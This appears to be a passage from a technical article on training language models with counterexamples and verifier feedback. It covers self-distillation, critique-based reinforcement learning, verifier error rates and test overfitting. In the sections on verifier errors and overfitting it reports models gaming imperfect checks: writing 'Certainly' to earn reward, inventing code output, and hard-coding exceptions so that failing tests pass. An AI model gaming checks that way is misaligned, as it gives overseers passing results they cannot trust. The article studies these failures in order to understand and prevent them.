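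Training a model on answers from a teacher that has seen the solution can also weaken its reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model solve 100 mathematics problems with and without the solution in its prompt. Including the solution shortened its answers from about 13,000 tokens to about 1,900 and reduced its use of words of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", from 183 times to nine. When they trained the model on 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in its prompt, its score on one competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on the same number of correct answers written without the solution lowered the score only to 51.0%.

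SDPO had a similar effect when the teacher saw full solutions, lowering accuracy by up to about 40%. The student learned to write as confidently as a model that already knew the answer, and it did less of the checking that helps it recover from mistakes. The damage was smaller when the teacher saw only the short final write-up, without the reasoning. Counterexamples reveal much less than a full solution, so they may also do less harm, but Kim and colleagues did not test them.

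Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested directly whether the recomputed probabilities change where the mistakes are. They marked the first wrong sentence in failed solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. They compared the change in the teacher's probabilities just after that sentence with the changes after correct sentences in the same solution, measured in standard deviations. They subtracted the effect of a placebo, a solution or critique from a different problem.

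When Qwen3-1.7B scored its own answers on one set of mathematics problems, putting a correct solution in the prompt produced an extra change of only 0.14 at the error. A critique written by GPT-5.2 produced 0.99, and one written by Qwen3-1.7B itself produced 0.25. Both critics had seen the same correct solution. The difference was that their critiques stated where the attempt went wrong, while Qwen3-1.7B with just the solution had to find the error as it scored the answer.

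In the critique, quoting the faulty sentence made the teacher react in the right place, and explaining the fault lowered the probability of the wrong continuation. When the critique included both, the teacher was also more likely to favour words such as "wait" and "actually" after an error, so this kind of feedback may preserve the self-checking that full solutions suppress.

A counterexample might have the same weakness as a correct solution. Tracing an output of 0 on [-3, -1] back to the line `best = 0` takes several steps of reasoning, which the model can't write out during the scoring pass. The demonstration by Hübotter and colleagues was an easy case because the feedback, "Don't include n", points almost directly to the mistake. A sensible remedy would be to have the model write a short diagnosis from the counterexample and then rescore its attempt with that diagnosis in the prompt.

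*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a similar change for worked solutions. The model first summarises the idea it needs and identifies its first wrong step. Training then ignores everything before that step, which protects the correct part of the attempt if the model has located the error correctly.

### Learning from a judge's critiques

Developers can also train on revised answers instead of rescored ones. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had Llama-3.1-8B attempt a task, read a critique and try again. They wanted the first attempt to improve, because users often won't supply a critique. Their two methods were:

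- *Self-distillation*, which trains the model to produce its second answer straight from the original task, without the critique. Unlike SDPO, it generates a complete new answer and checks it against the reward.
- *Feedback modeling*, which adds an exercise to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model also learns to predict the critique that its attempt will receive.

The critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times larger than the learner. They were judgments rather than verified counterexamples, though a separate reward scored the answers. The table shows first-attempt accuracy in percent.

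| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

The first three tasks are reasoning puzzles, and MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems. The "two attempts" version of GRPO let the model revise its answer after reading the critique during training, and rewarded both answers. This improved second attempts, but on most tasks first attempts were no better than with ordinary GRPO. The reward encouraged the model to use critiques well but did not directly encourage it to do without them. Song and colleagues describe the two versions of GRPO as similar on first attempts, but Binary Matrix is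 a large exception, with 95.0% against 12.5%.

The choice of baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward, turned out to be important. Suppose the critique is so helpful that 95% of second attempts succeed. If training compares second attempts with one another in groups of eight, then about two thirds of the groups succeed completely and produce no update, even though every answer in them is a good example to learn from. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the *first* attempts:

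$$A_i = R(x, y_i^{\text{second}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_j^{\text{first}})$$

If one first attempt in eight succeeded, each correct revision has an advantage of 0.875. The updates stop only when the model succeeds without the critique.

It is less obvious why predicting critiques should improve answers. Song and colleagues analyse a simplified model of early training in which an attempt earns a reward with small probability $p$. They show that it takes on the order of $1/p$ attempts to estimate even one component of the update reliably, and that the few successes may change the model's internal representations in only a few directions. Failed attempts also get critiques, so predicting critiques can train the other directions too. The proof assumes the critiques are varied enough to cover those directions.

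When Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct, self-distillation did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Because the task, the reward and the training method stayed the same, this is good evidence that the content of the feedback can matter in training. But a much larger judge may know things that the learner doesn't, so part of the gain could come from learning from a stronger model, which a failing test would not offer.

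They also tried Feedback Descent, which uses critiques to revise text without changing the model's weights. It scored 8.25 out of 10 on story writing, compared with 6.83 for ordinary GRPO, but barely improved on the untrained model on the three puzzles. Better instructions or examples can apparently improve a story, but these puzzles seem to require a skill the small model lacked.

### Rewarding failures that lead to a fix

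An earlier method, RLEF (2024), trained models to write code over several attempts with test results in the prompt. *MURPHY* (Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues, 2025) describes RLEF as using an older reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a second language model to estimate future rewards. The paper's method, Murphy, doesn't use a second model, and it passes rewards backwards from a successful repair to the failed program that preceded it.

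Murphy samples eight programs for each task. Each program that fails goes back into a prompt with its failed tests, and the model writes eight repairs for it. The reward is the share of tests passed. In the main version, a failed program then receives the best reward among itself and its repairs:

$$\tilde{r}(v) = \max\Big(r(v),\ \max_{u \in C(v)} \tilde{r}(u)\Big)$$

Here $C(v)$ is the set of repairs made from program $v$. GRPO then compares these adjusted rewards within each group.

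This can restart training where an ordinary score would stall. Suppose four versions of `largest` each score 0.9. If a repair of the first one passes everything, its adjusted reward rises to 1 and the group average becomes 0.925, so the first program has an advantage of 0.075 and the others have -0.025. However, the first program may be no better than the others. It could be identical to them and have had a luckier repair, and the update makes its faulty line more likely along with the rest of the program.

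The more reliable lesson comes from the group of repairs, where the model learns which responses to a failing test work. The results in the table fit this. They compare Murphy with GRPO when each could generate 72 programs per task during training, and show the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt and within three attempts, with feedback from visible tests between attempts.

| Model and benchmark | GRPO, first | Murphy, first | GRPO, within three | Murphy, within three |
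|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 77.4 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 45.9 | 44.7 | 57.2 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 10.6 | 7.0 | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 41.3 | 45.5 | 43.7 | 52.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MBPP | 32.9 | 29.3 | 35.8 | 39.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

On HumanEval and MBPP, Murphy's advantage was larger after feedback than before it, and on MBPP its first attempts were slightly worse. Murphy showed no clear gain on the harder BigCodeBench problems. The HumanEval margins also depend on which version of GRPO is used for comparison, because GRPO did better there with eight programs per task than with 72. Murphy's lead over the eight-program version within three attempts was 2.6 points for Qwen and 4.1 for OLMo.

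A later version of *MURPHY* compares the method with multi-attempt GRPO, which gives the model the same kind of feedback but rewards every program in a sequence according to the final result. All three models tested solved more HumanEval and MBPP problems within three attempts when trained with Murphy. On LiveCodeBench, Murphy beat the best competing method by about four points on medium and hard problems when each model had five attempts.

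This kind of training makes the model better at using counterexamples, so it suits a coding agent that will always have tests to run. SDPO and the methods of Song and colleagues instead try to make counterexamples unnecessary.

### Combining the two signals

A simple way to combine rewards and counterexamples is to score each candidate on the counterexamples collected so far. Suppose these are [-3, -1], [-8, -2, -5] and [-4]. Of the two faulty `largest` programs that each passed nine of ten tests, the one that starts at 0 gets all three wrong, while the one that ignores the last number gets the last two right. Their scores are now 0 and 2/3, so GRPO would have a difference to learn from. The scores still don't show what is wrong with either program, and a program could score well by handling only the stored cases.

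Researchers combined reinforcement learning with counterexamples in work on loop invariants before today's language models. In *Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification* (2018), Si, Dai and colleagues trained a neural network, Code2Inv, to build an invariant piece by piece while a checker tested the results. It solved 106 of 133 problems, compared with 100 for a system based on decision trees and 73 and 77 for two search-based systems. Code2Inv also used information about the structure of each program, so its lead can't be attributed to counterexamples alone.

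Hübotter and colleagues combined the two signals by averaging their advantages:

$$A = \lambda A^{\text{GRPO}} + (1-\lambda) A^{\text{SDPO}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.9, the mixture did much better than SDPO alone on the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, where the teacher's judgement was least reliable, and slightly worse on stronger models. But those scores came from the training problems, where SDPO looks best. The reward might help more on new problems, since GRPO was the method that generalised when Adhinarta and colleagues separated training problems from new ones.

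Maniparambil and colleagues did test a mixture on tasks unlike the training set. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 Knights and Knaves puzzles with four to eight characters, then tested it on puzzles with nine to eleven. GRPO alone reached 50.9%. Also penalizing the passages that a critique identified as wrong raised this to about 56.4%. Combining GRPO with a teacher that could read the solution reached 56.7%, and adding critiques to that method raised it to 60.6%. When the model wrote the critiques itself, with the correct solution in view, the result was still 59.3%, and the critiques took only 6% of the training time.

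A smaller trial used four puzzles that a related model had failed to solve in 64 attempts, chosen so that GRPO would have almost nothing to learn from. GRPO solved one by chance and never solved the other three. When critiques supplied the advantage whenever every attempt in a group failed, the model solved two of those three. The trial ran each method only once, but it tested richer feedback where a scalar reward is least useful.

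## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

Most of the experiments so far relied on a verifier that was exact or nearly so. Agents doing ordinary work seldom have one, because a test suite can miss faults or contain wrong expected outputs.

These two mistakes affect a refinement loop in opposite ways. If the tests for `largest` include no list of negative numbers, they accept the faulty program. This false acceptance ends the loop, so nobody looks for the fault. If a test wrongly lists -3 as the largest number in [-3, -1], it rejects every correct program. This false counterexample keeps the loop running and pushes the agent to break working code, since only a program with a mistake or a special exception for that list can pass.

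### What a verifier's silence proves

When a verifier reports no failure, it may have proved that none exists, or it may just not have found one. The table ranks five common verifiers by how strongly a report of no failure indicates that none exists.

| Verifier | What it means if the verifier reports no failure |
|---|---|
| Complete proof | The candidate meets the formal specification on every input |
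| Bounded check | No failure exists up to a set size or number of steps |
| Test suite | The candidate passed the cases in the suite |
| Simulator | The candidate passed the runs tried in an imitation of the real system |
| Language-model judge | A model noticed nothing wrong |

Even a complete proof can miss the intended task if the formal specification is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR, cites an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues. These included statements so empty that proving them gives no evidence about the intended task.

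A bounded check can run `largest` on all 1,463 lists of one to three whole numbers from -5 to 5. It will certainly catch the program that starts at 0, but it can't catch a fault that appears only in longer lists. A test suite can have gaps anywhere. When researchers made the HumanEval test suite 80 times larger, measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. A simulator may also behave differently from the real system, although a thorough one may still find more faults than a poor test suite.

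Judges come last because they can miss visible faults. On a set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A simple program that compared final answers accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, often because of how the model had written them.

The ranking does not apply to rejections, because a failing test with the right expected output proves that the program is wrong, however small the suite. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines a *falsifier* as a tool that reports only real failures but can miss some. A test suite is a falsifier only if its expected outputs are correct. In one study in the survey, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to strengthen weak suites rejected a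 patch known to be correct.

### Retrying until something passes

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The verifier accepts every correct candidate and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability $p$, and wrong but accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. If the agent retries until something passes, the probability that the accepted candidate is correct is

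$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\big[(1-p)(1-f)\big]^{k-1}p=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that the verifier rejects an attempt. With $p$ at 5% and $f$ at 2%, the result is 0.05/0.069, or about 72%. The verifier catches 98% of wrong candidates, but the agent produces 19 wrong candidates for each correct one, so more than a quarter of the accepted candidates are wrong. More retries can't improve this share.

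Many verifiers also reject some correct work. If the verifier accepts a share $\tau$ of correct candidates, the chance that any one attempt passes is $s = \tau p + (1-p)f$. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the probability of ending with a correct candidate after at most $N$ attempts is

$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big)$$

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and the second is the chance that anything passes. If $\tau$ is 80% in the example, the first factor falls from 72% to 68%. With ten attempts, the agent ends with a correct candidate 31% of the time, a wrong one 15% of the time, and nothing 54% of the time. With 40 attempts, the figures are 62%, 29% and 9%. The extra attempts mainly make the agent more likely to end with a candidate, and nearly a third of those candidates are wrong.

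If $f$ is zero, the first factor is 1 for any $\tau$ above zero, so false rejections only add extra attempts. They matter more when attempts are limited. In Iyengar's data on software repair, a single patch from an agent fixed the problem 32.5% of the time. When a language-model judge filtered the patches, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt to replace a good patch that the judge rejected.

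These formulas apply to one task at a time. Suppose $p$ is 10% on half of the tasks and zero on the other half, so the average is still 5%. With unlimited retries, 85% of accepted candidates are correct on the first half and none on the second, so 42% are correct overall instead of 72%. A candidate that passes on the first attempt is still correct 72% of the time, but one that passes after 20 rejections is correct only 35% of the time, because a long run of failures suggests that the agent can't solve the task.

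Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found that mathematics solutions accepted by an automatic verifier were wrong more often when the problem had needed more attempts. Human experts rechecked accepted solutions and judged 28% of them wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. Two language-model judges put the last figure at only 24.4% and 12.6%, so a second automatic check would have missed much of the problem.

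### Why a weak model cannot always catch up

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether cheap models could match expensive ones by making many more attempts, as many researchers hoped at the time. The models solved short programming exercises, with the ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger test suite to determine which programs were correct. For some weaker models, the programs that the verifier accepted were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could let those models catch up.

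They also assigned a penalty to wrong programs, since a hidden bug can do more harm than a missing program. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best limit on attempts was often below ten. The two-group example shows why. After 14 rejections, the next candidate to pass is more likely to be wrong than right, so if the penalty for a wrong program equals the value of a correct one, the agent should stop there.

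Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false acceptances, and Iyengar later found that $f$ rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. These findings are compatible because the two measures have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, while $f$ is the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accept. If a model has $p$ at 20% and $f$ at 5%, 17% of its accepted programs are wrong. For a better model with $p$ at 90% and $f$ at 30%, only 3% are wrong. The better model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them, so developers should measure a verifier again whenever they change the model.

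Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The share of correct work among accepted candidates depends on the verifier only through $f/\tau$, as dividing the formula through by $\tau$ shows, so extra votes lower this share if they raise $f$ by a larger factor than $\tau$. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On the mathematics problems, nine calls raised $\tau$ from 93.1% to 95.5% but also raised $f$ from 50.7% to 53.4%, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, $f$ fell by a quarter, and the share of correct final answers rose by up to 4.8 points.

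### When feedback raises both $p$ and $f$

Counterexamples break the assumption that attempts are independent, because each one is meant to improve the next attempt. If they raise $p$ from 5% to 20% and $f$ stays at 2%, the share of accepted candidates that are correct rises from 72% to 93%. But counterexamples can also raise $f$, because they reveal what the verifier checks, and the agent's next candidate may fix the reported case while keeping a fault that the verifier doesn't check for. If $p$ and $f$ are both 20%, only 56% of accepted candidates are correct.

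The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1}{f}$$

Feedback therefore improves accepted work only if it multiplies the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, by more than it multiplies $f$. Raising $p$ from 5% to 20% multiplies these odds by 4.75, so accepted work gets worse if $f$ rises from 2% to more than 9.5%. The loop may still solve more tasks in a limited number of attempts, but users should trust each result less.

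*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches that passed a generated test failed the project's hidden tests, before and after feedback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote patches for 449 reported issues in real software, and a separate system wrote a test for each issue from its description. The first patch passed the generated test on 229 issues, but 50 of those patches (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The other 220 patches went through up to 15 rounds of repair guided by the generated test. Only 22 then passed it, and 14 of those (63.6%) failed the hidden tests.

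The repaired issues were also harder, so $p$ was probably lower on them, which would have raised the share of wrong patches even without steering. Ahmed and colleagues also hid the test and told the model only whether the test had passed. With Claude, 8 of 14 accepted repairs were then wrong. With GPT-4o, 11 of 16 were wrong, compared with 13 of 22 with the test shown. These samples are too small to show whether the detailed feedback steered the models toward wrong patches that the tests accept. Agents can also deliberately exploit such gaps in tests.

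A feedback loop can make answers worse even if it doesn't stop at the first acceptance. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. After each of five turns, a fresh verifier's verdict and explanation went into the next prompt, so a false acceptance became evidence for the model's next answer. Depending on the model, 75.9% to 98.5% of initially wrong answers had received at least one false acceptance by the fifth turn. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models, by as much as 17.2 points. When GPT-4 checked its own graph colourings, it made the opposite mistake and rejected nearly all the correct ones.

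### Which errors averaging can remove

Training on rewards can tolerate a surprisingly inaccurate verifier, provided its errors are random. A correct answer earns an average reward of $\tau$ and a wrong one earns $f$, so the difference that training can use is

$$J = \tau - f$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with this kind of noise. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$. It often misjudges individual answers, but correct answers still receive more reward on average. In their idealised model, training with any positive $J$ eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect verifier, only more slowly. If $J$ is zero, training doesn't improve accuracy, and if $J$ is negative, training reduces it. In their Python programming experiments, training also went from improving accuracy to reducing it when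 $J$ fell below zero.

Real training runs are finite, so noise can also lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which $J$ alone would not predict.

Averaging does not remove errors that depend on what the model writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic and built specific errors into an otherwise exact verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and later caught up. False acceptances did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", a model learned to write the word, and its accuracy levelled off at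 64.3%. When the trigger was "python", the model began to write code with invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the exact verifier. The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly because training made the triggers more common.

A false counterexample can harm a consistent learner more than a noisy reward harms GRPO. Suppose a CEGIS loop has stored 30 counterexamples, each with a 2% chance of being false. The probability that at least one is false is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. A single false counterexample can permanently rule out the correct answer, as in the earlier $ax + b$ task. By contrast, if 2% of a reward's verdicts are reversed at random, $J$ is still 0.96, and the noise barely slows training. CEGIS treats every counterexample as certain, which lets it learn a lot from each one but also makes it vulnerable to false ones.

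A learner could instead look for a candidate that fits most of its counterexamples, but it could then ignore [-3, -1] if that were the only list of negative numbers it had seen, because it can't tell a rare true case from an error. Rechecking a counterexample before storing it is safer. Running the test again exposes a random fault, such as a timeout on a busy machine. But if the expected output is wrong, every rerun fails in the same way, and a reward based on that test has the same error. Only a different check, such as working out the answer independently, can expose it.

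Rechecking counterexamples cannot catch false acceptances, because a verifier that accepts a wrong answer returns no counterexample to recheck. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a complete record of training, with every answer, verdict and weight, is not enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong. If the verifier would give the same verdicts whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, the records would be identical in both cases. The argument also covers counterexample feedback, since a fault the verifier misses produces no counterexample in either case. Outside information can distinguish the two cases. In their experiments, audits that revealed whether some accepted answers were correct let them reverse a trend in which a language model's reward rose while its accuracy fell.

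### Wrong advice and useless advice about drawings

Drawings have no exact verifier, so a loop that edits them has to rely on an imperfect one. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) studied this with TikZ, a language that describes diagrams in code. A model received the code for a drawing and an instruction, such as removing the teeth from a shark. A verifier scored the result and explained what was wrong, and the model could revise its work over up to five steps. Human annotators rated the images separately, which made it possible to check whether the verifier was right.

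The verifiers tended to accept edits. When Gemini 3 Flash checked its own edits with access to both code and image, it approved 95% of the perfect ones, but 29% of the edits it approved were not perfect. When Qwen3-VL-30B checked its own edits, 72% of those it approved were not perfect. These figures use the score threshold that best balanced each verifier's errors.

Useful feedback helped the weaker model, Qwen, more. Qwen started with 20 to 24 perfect edits out of 100 and reached 33 to 36 with explanations from Gemini. Part of the gain came from trying again, since a dummy verifier that always reported the edit as missing helped Qwen about as much as Qwen's own feedback did. The same dummy made Gemini worse, because Gemini started with about 75 perfect edits and the false rejections led it to change drawings that were already right.

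For Gemini, the best ordinary verifier added only two perfect edits. The best result, 85, came from a program that measured how closely the image matched known perfect answers and gave no explanation. It could stop the loop once an edit was right and let the others continue. Nobody would have those answers in practice, but the result shows that a strong model may gain more from an accurate decision to stop than from advice.

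Reux and colleagues then coded 138 feedback steps by hand, recording for each whether the drawing was already perfect, whether the feedback was correct, and whether the next version was better, worse or unchanged. Wrong feedback mostly described things that were not in the image or relied on a misreading of the instruction, so it acted as a false counterexample. Correct feedback often failed too. Some of it was vague, gave no direction or covered only part of the problem, and some criticised the drawing in general without addressing the instruction.

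The model also sometimes ignored correct feedback or made changes that weren't visible in the drawing, such as reformatting the code. Most steps left the quality unchanged, mainly because Qwen could not turn the feedback into a working edit. When a step produced a perfect drawing, the feedback had named the fault precisely, explained what to change, covered every remaining problem and kept to the instruction. But these qualities usually appeared together, so the study can't show which matter most. The findings also imply that a more accurate verifier may not improve the loop if its correct comments are still too vague to act on.

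### When true counterexamples lead nowhere

A loop can also fail when every counterexample is genuine. Boetius and colleagues studied neural network repair, in which a verifier finds an input that violates the specification. The repair step then adjusts the weights so that the network is correct on all the inputs found so far and still performs as well as possible on its original task. The inputs are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible counterexamples.

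For linear models and single neurons with simple specifications, the loop provably ends if the verifier returns the *worst* violation each time. The worst violation can always be found at one of the finitely many corners of the permitted input region. For full networks, the loop can run forever if the inputs are unbounded. These results don't settle the more common case of a full network with bounded inputs.

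The guarantee disappears if the verifier may return any violation. In their example, the network computes $\theta - x$, and the result must not be negative for any $x$ between 0 and 1. The weight $\theta$ therefore has to be at least 1. The repair step picks the smallest weight that handles the stored inputs, starting from 0. If the verifier returns the worst violation, $x = 1$, the first repair sets $\theta$ to 1 and the loop ends. Suppose it returns these inputs instead:

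$$\tfrac16,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac3{10},\ \tfrac13,\ \dots,\ \tfrac12-\tfrac1{N+2},\ \dots$$

Each counterexample is a true violation, and each repair raises $\theta$ just enough to fix it. But $\theta$ never reaches one half, and the network remains wrong on more than half of its inputs no matter how long the loop runs. When the sensor's limit could be any real number, the loop also ran forever, but it brought the error close to zero.

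In practice, this possibility mattered less than the time needed to find the worst violation. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks that recognise handwritten digits and networks that control aircraft. They usually needed fewer repairs when the verifier returned the worst violation, but stopping at the first violation was faster overall in most cases. On the digit network, starting with a falsifier was faster still, because it was about ten times quicker than the verifier, and it sometimes found larger violations. They called the verifier only when the falsifier found nothing more, because only the verifier could prove that the repair was complete. The same approach would suit a coding agent, which could run quick tests during repair and a slower, stronger check before anyone accepts the result.

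### Replaying a simulator's failures

Suppose a company tests its payments agent against a simulated bank, with the specification that the agent must never pay an invoice twice. In one run the bank does not reply in time, the agent resends the payment, and the simulator records two payments. The real bank, however, gives every payment request an identifier and ignores repeats. Training the agent never to resend a payment would prevent the simulated failure, but some requests never reach the real bank, and those invoices would go unpaid.

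To apply CEGAR's replay step, the company would send the same requests to a test account at the real bank, in the same order and with the same delay. If the bank pays twice, the agent needs a repair. If it pays once, the company should find the first step where the two runs differ, which is the bank's response to the repeated request, and correct the simulator there rather than the agent. The correction should cover all repeated requests, since an exception for this one invoice would let the same false alarm return with the next one.

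The replay should use the agent's recorded actions, because a language model may act differently on a second run, which could hide a real failure. Chance in the environment can also hide one. If a failure occurs in one replay out of ten, it takes 22 replays to have a 90% chance of seeing it, so a single clean replay is weak evidence that the alarm was false. If a failure would do serious harm, the company has to replay it on an isolated copy of the system, which can differ from the original.

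An ordinary simulator can also hide real failures, whereas CEGAR's simplified model never misses a violation. For example, if the simulated bank never loses a request, no test will show what the agent does when the real bank loses one. Replaying failures can't uncover this gap, because there is no failure to replay. To find it, the company has to run logs from the real bank through the simulator and look for events that the simulator cannot reproduce.

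## How can an agent pass the counterexamples without meeting the specification?

An agent that receives the counterexample [-3, -1] can repair the `largest` program by starting from the first number in the list. It can also leave the fault in place and add an exception:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    if numbers == [-3, -1]:
        return -1
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
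            best = n
    return best
```

This program passes all ten tests but still returns 0 for [-4, -2]. It uses *hard-coding*, in which a program stores the answers to particular cases instead of working them out. Hard-coding is an extreme form of *overfitting*, which means fitting the cases seen so far but failing on others. An agent can also overfit by accident, when it guesses a rule that happens to hold on every case it has seen.

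An agent can pass the counterexamples by hard-coding an exception for each one. Suppose the verifier runs the earlier bounded check on all 1,463 short lists of numbers from -5 to 5, and the original program fails on the 155 lists that contain only negative numbers. The verifier keeps finding counterexamples until the program has exceptions for all 155. It then correctly accepts the program, which now gives the right answer on every list in that range. A complete verifier can therefore rule out wrong answers from hard-coding in a finite domain, but only after the agent has hard-coded every failing case. With billions of possible inputs, the agent would run out of rounds first. A test suite may never expose the hard-coding. If [-3, -1] is the suite's only list of negative numbers, the agent needs just one exception to pass.

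### Overfitting in synthesis

CEGIS never returns a wrong program if its verifier is complete, but it can still overfit along the way by proposing wrong candidates that happen to fit the stored counterexamples. Each such proposal adds another round, and larger candidate spaces contain more of these candidates. In the earlier task of finding $2x + 1$ among the functions $ax + b$, the counterexample at $x = 0$ left four candidates, three of them wrong. If the space also allowed a term $cx^2$, with $c$ from 0 to 3, the same counterexample would leave 15 wrong candidates. Adding the counterexample at $x = 1$ would still leave two wrong candidates, $x^2 + x + 1$ and $2x^2 + 1$, whereas it left none in the smaller space.

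In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) tested five synthesis tools on 180 loop-invariant problems. They varied the *grammar*, the rules for which candidates a tool may propose, from simple equalities to arbitrary integer arithmetic. Larger grammars let the tools solve some new problems but made them fail on others. For example, when the grammar was expanded to include multiplication by a constant, the tool CVC4 failed on 21 problems it had solved with smaller grammars.

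A larger space also takes longer to search, so they counted rounds in one tool to separate this cause from overfitting. When a larger grammar slowed the tool down, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67% of cases and rose in 27%. Search was therefore the more common cause, but overfitting was also substantial. On one problem, the number of rounds rose from 19 with a small grammar to 88 with the largest, and the time rose from 0.3 to 68 seconds.

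They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If the grammar can express every function on a finite set of inputs, then for every learner there is some problem it can't solve without seeing every input, even if the verifier picks the most helpful counterexamples. Another learner could solve that problem with fewer inputs, so the number needed depends on which candidates a learner tries first. Language models write in programming languages that can express any lookup table. Their main protection against memorizing counterexamples is probably a habit of writing ordinary code, which training or repeatedly failing a test can weaken.

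### Repairs that fit only the tests

Researchers in automatic program repair have long faced this problem with test suites. They call a patch *plausible* if it passes the tests and *correct* if it does what the developers intended. According to Ahmed and colleagues, *Is the cure worse than the disease?*, a study of student programs, showed that overfitting was serious even before language models.

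Researchers disagree about how much overfitting matters now. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a later analysis that found overfitting less of a problem than people had assumed, and therefore counts any plausible patch as a success. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) found that language models still often produce overfitted patches, and that developers' tests can miss them.

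In one example from Ahmed and colleagues, Django, a framework for building websites, displayed some stored data in the wrong format. The model's first patch failed a generated test that used the value `{"foo": "bar"}`. Its next patch passed that test but showed an empty placeholder for data that the correct format could not represent, while the project's hidden tests required that data to appear as plain text.

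Across all the issues, repair against visible tests raised the share of wrong patches among those accepted by about four percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three for GPT-4o. Claude's eight correct repairs amounted to a net gain of five, because the first patch had already solved one of those issues and the repair loop broke two other patches that had been correct.

### How much feedback can reveal about hidden tests

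Suppose a developer draws $n$ test inputs at random from those the program will face in use, and keeps them hidden. The measured failure rate is the share of these tests that the final candidate fails. The true failure rate is its chance of failing on a new input. For a candidate chosen without any knowledge of the tests, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how misleading the measured rate can be:

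$$P(\text{true rate} - \text{measured rate} > \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Feedback breaks this guarantee, because the agent can now adapt its candidate to the tests. But the candidate can depend on them only through the verifier's answers. If the verifier returns $b$ bits in each of $k$ rounds, there are at most $2^{bk}$ possible sequences of answers. Once we fix the agent's random choices, each sequence leads to one final candidate, so there are at most $2^{bk}$ of those as well. The chance that the measured rate is misleading for any of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, or $2^{bk}e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

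$$\sqrt{\frac{bk\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The table gives this bound for 1,000 tests, ten rounds and a $\delta$ of 5%.

| Feedback in each round | Bits | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.04 |
| Accepted or rejected | 1 | 0.07 |
| Number of tests passed | about 10 | 0.19 |
| A counterexample of 100 bits | 100 | 0.59 |

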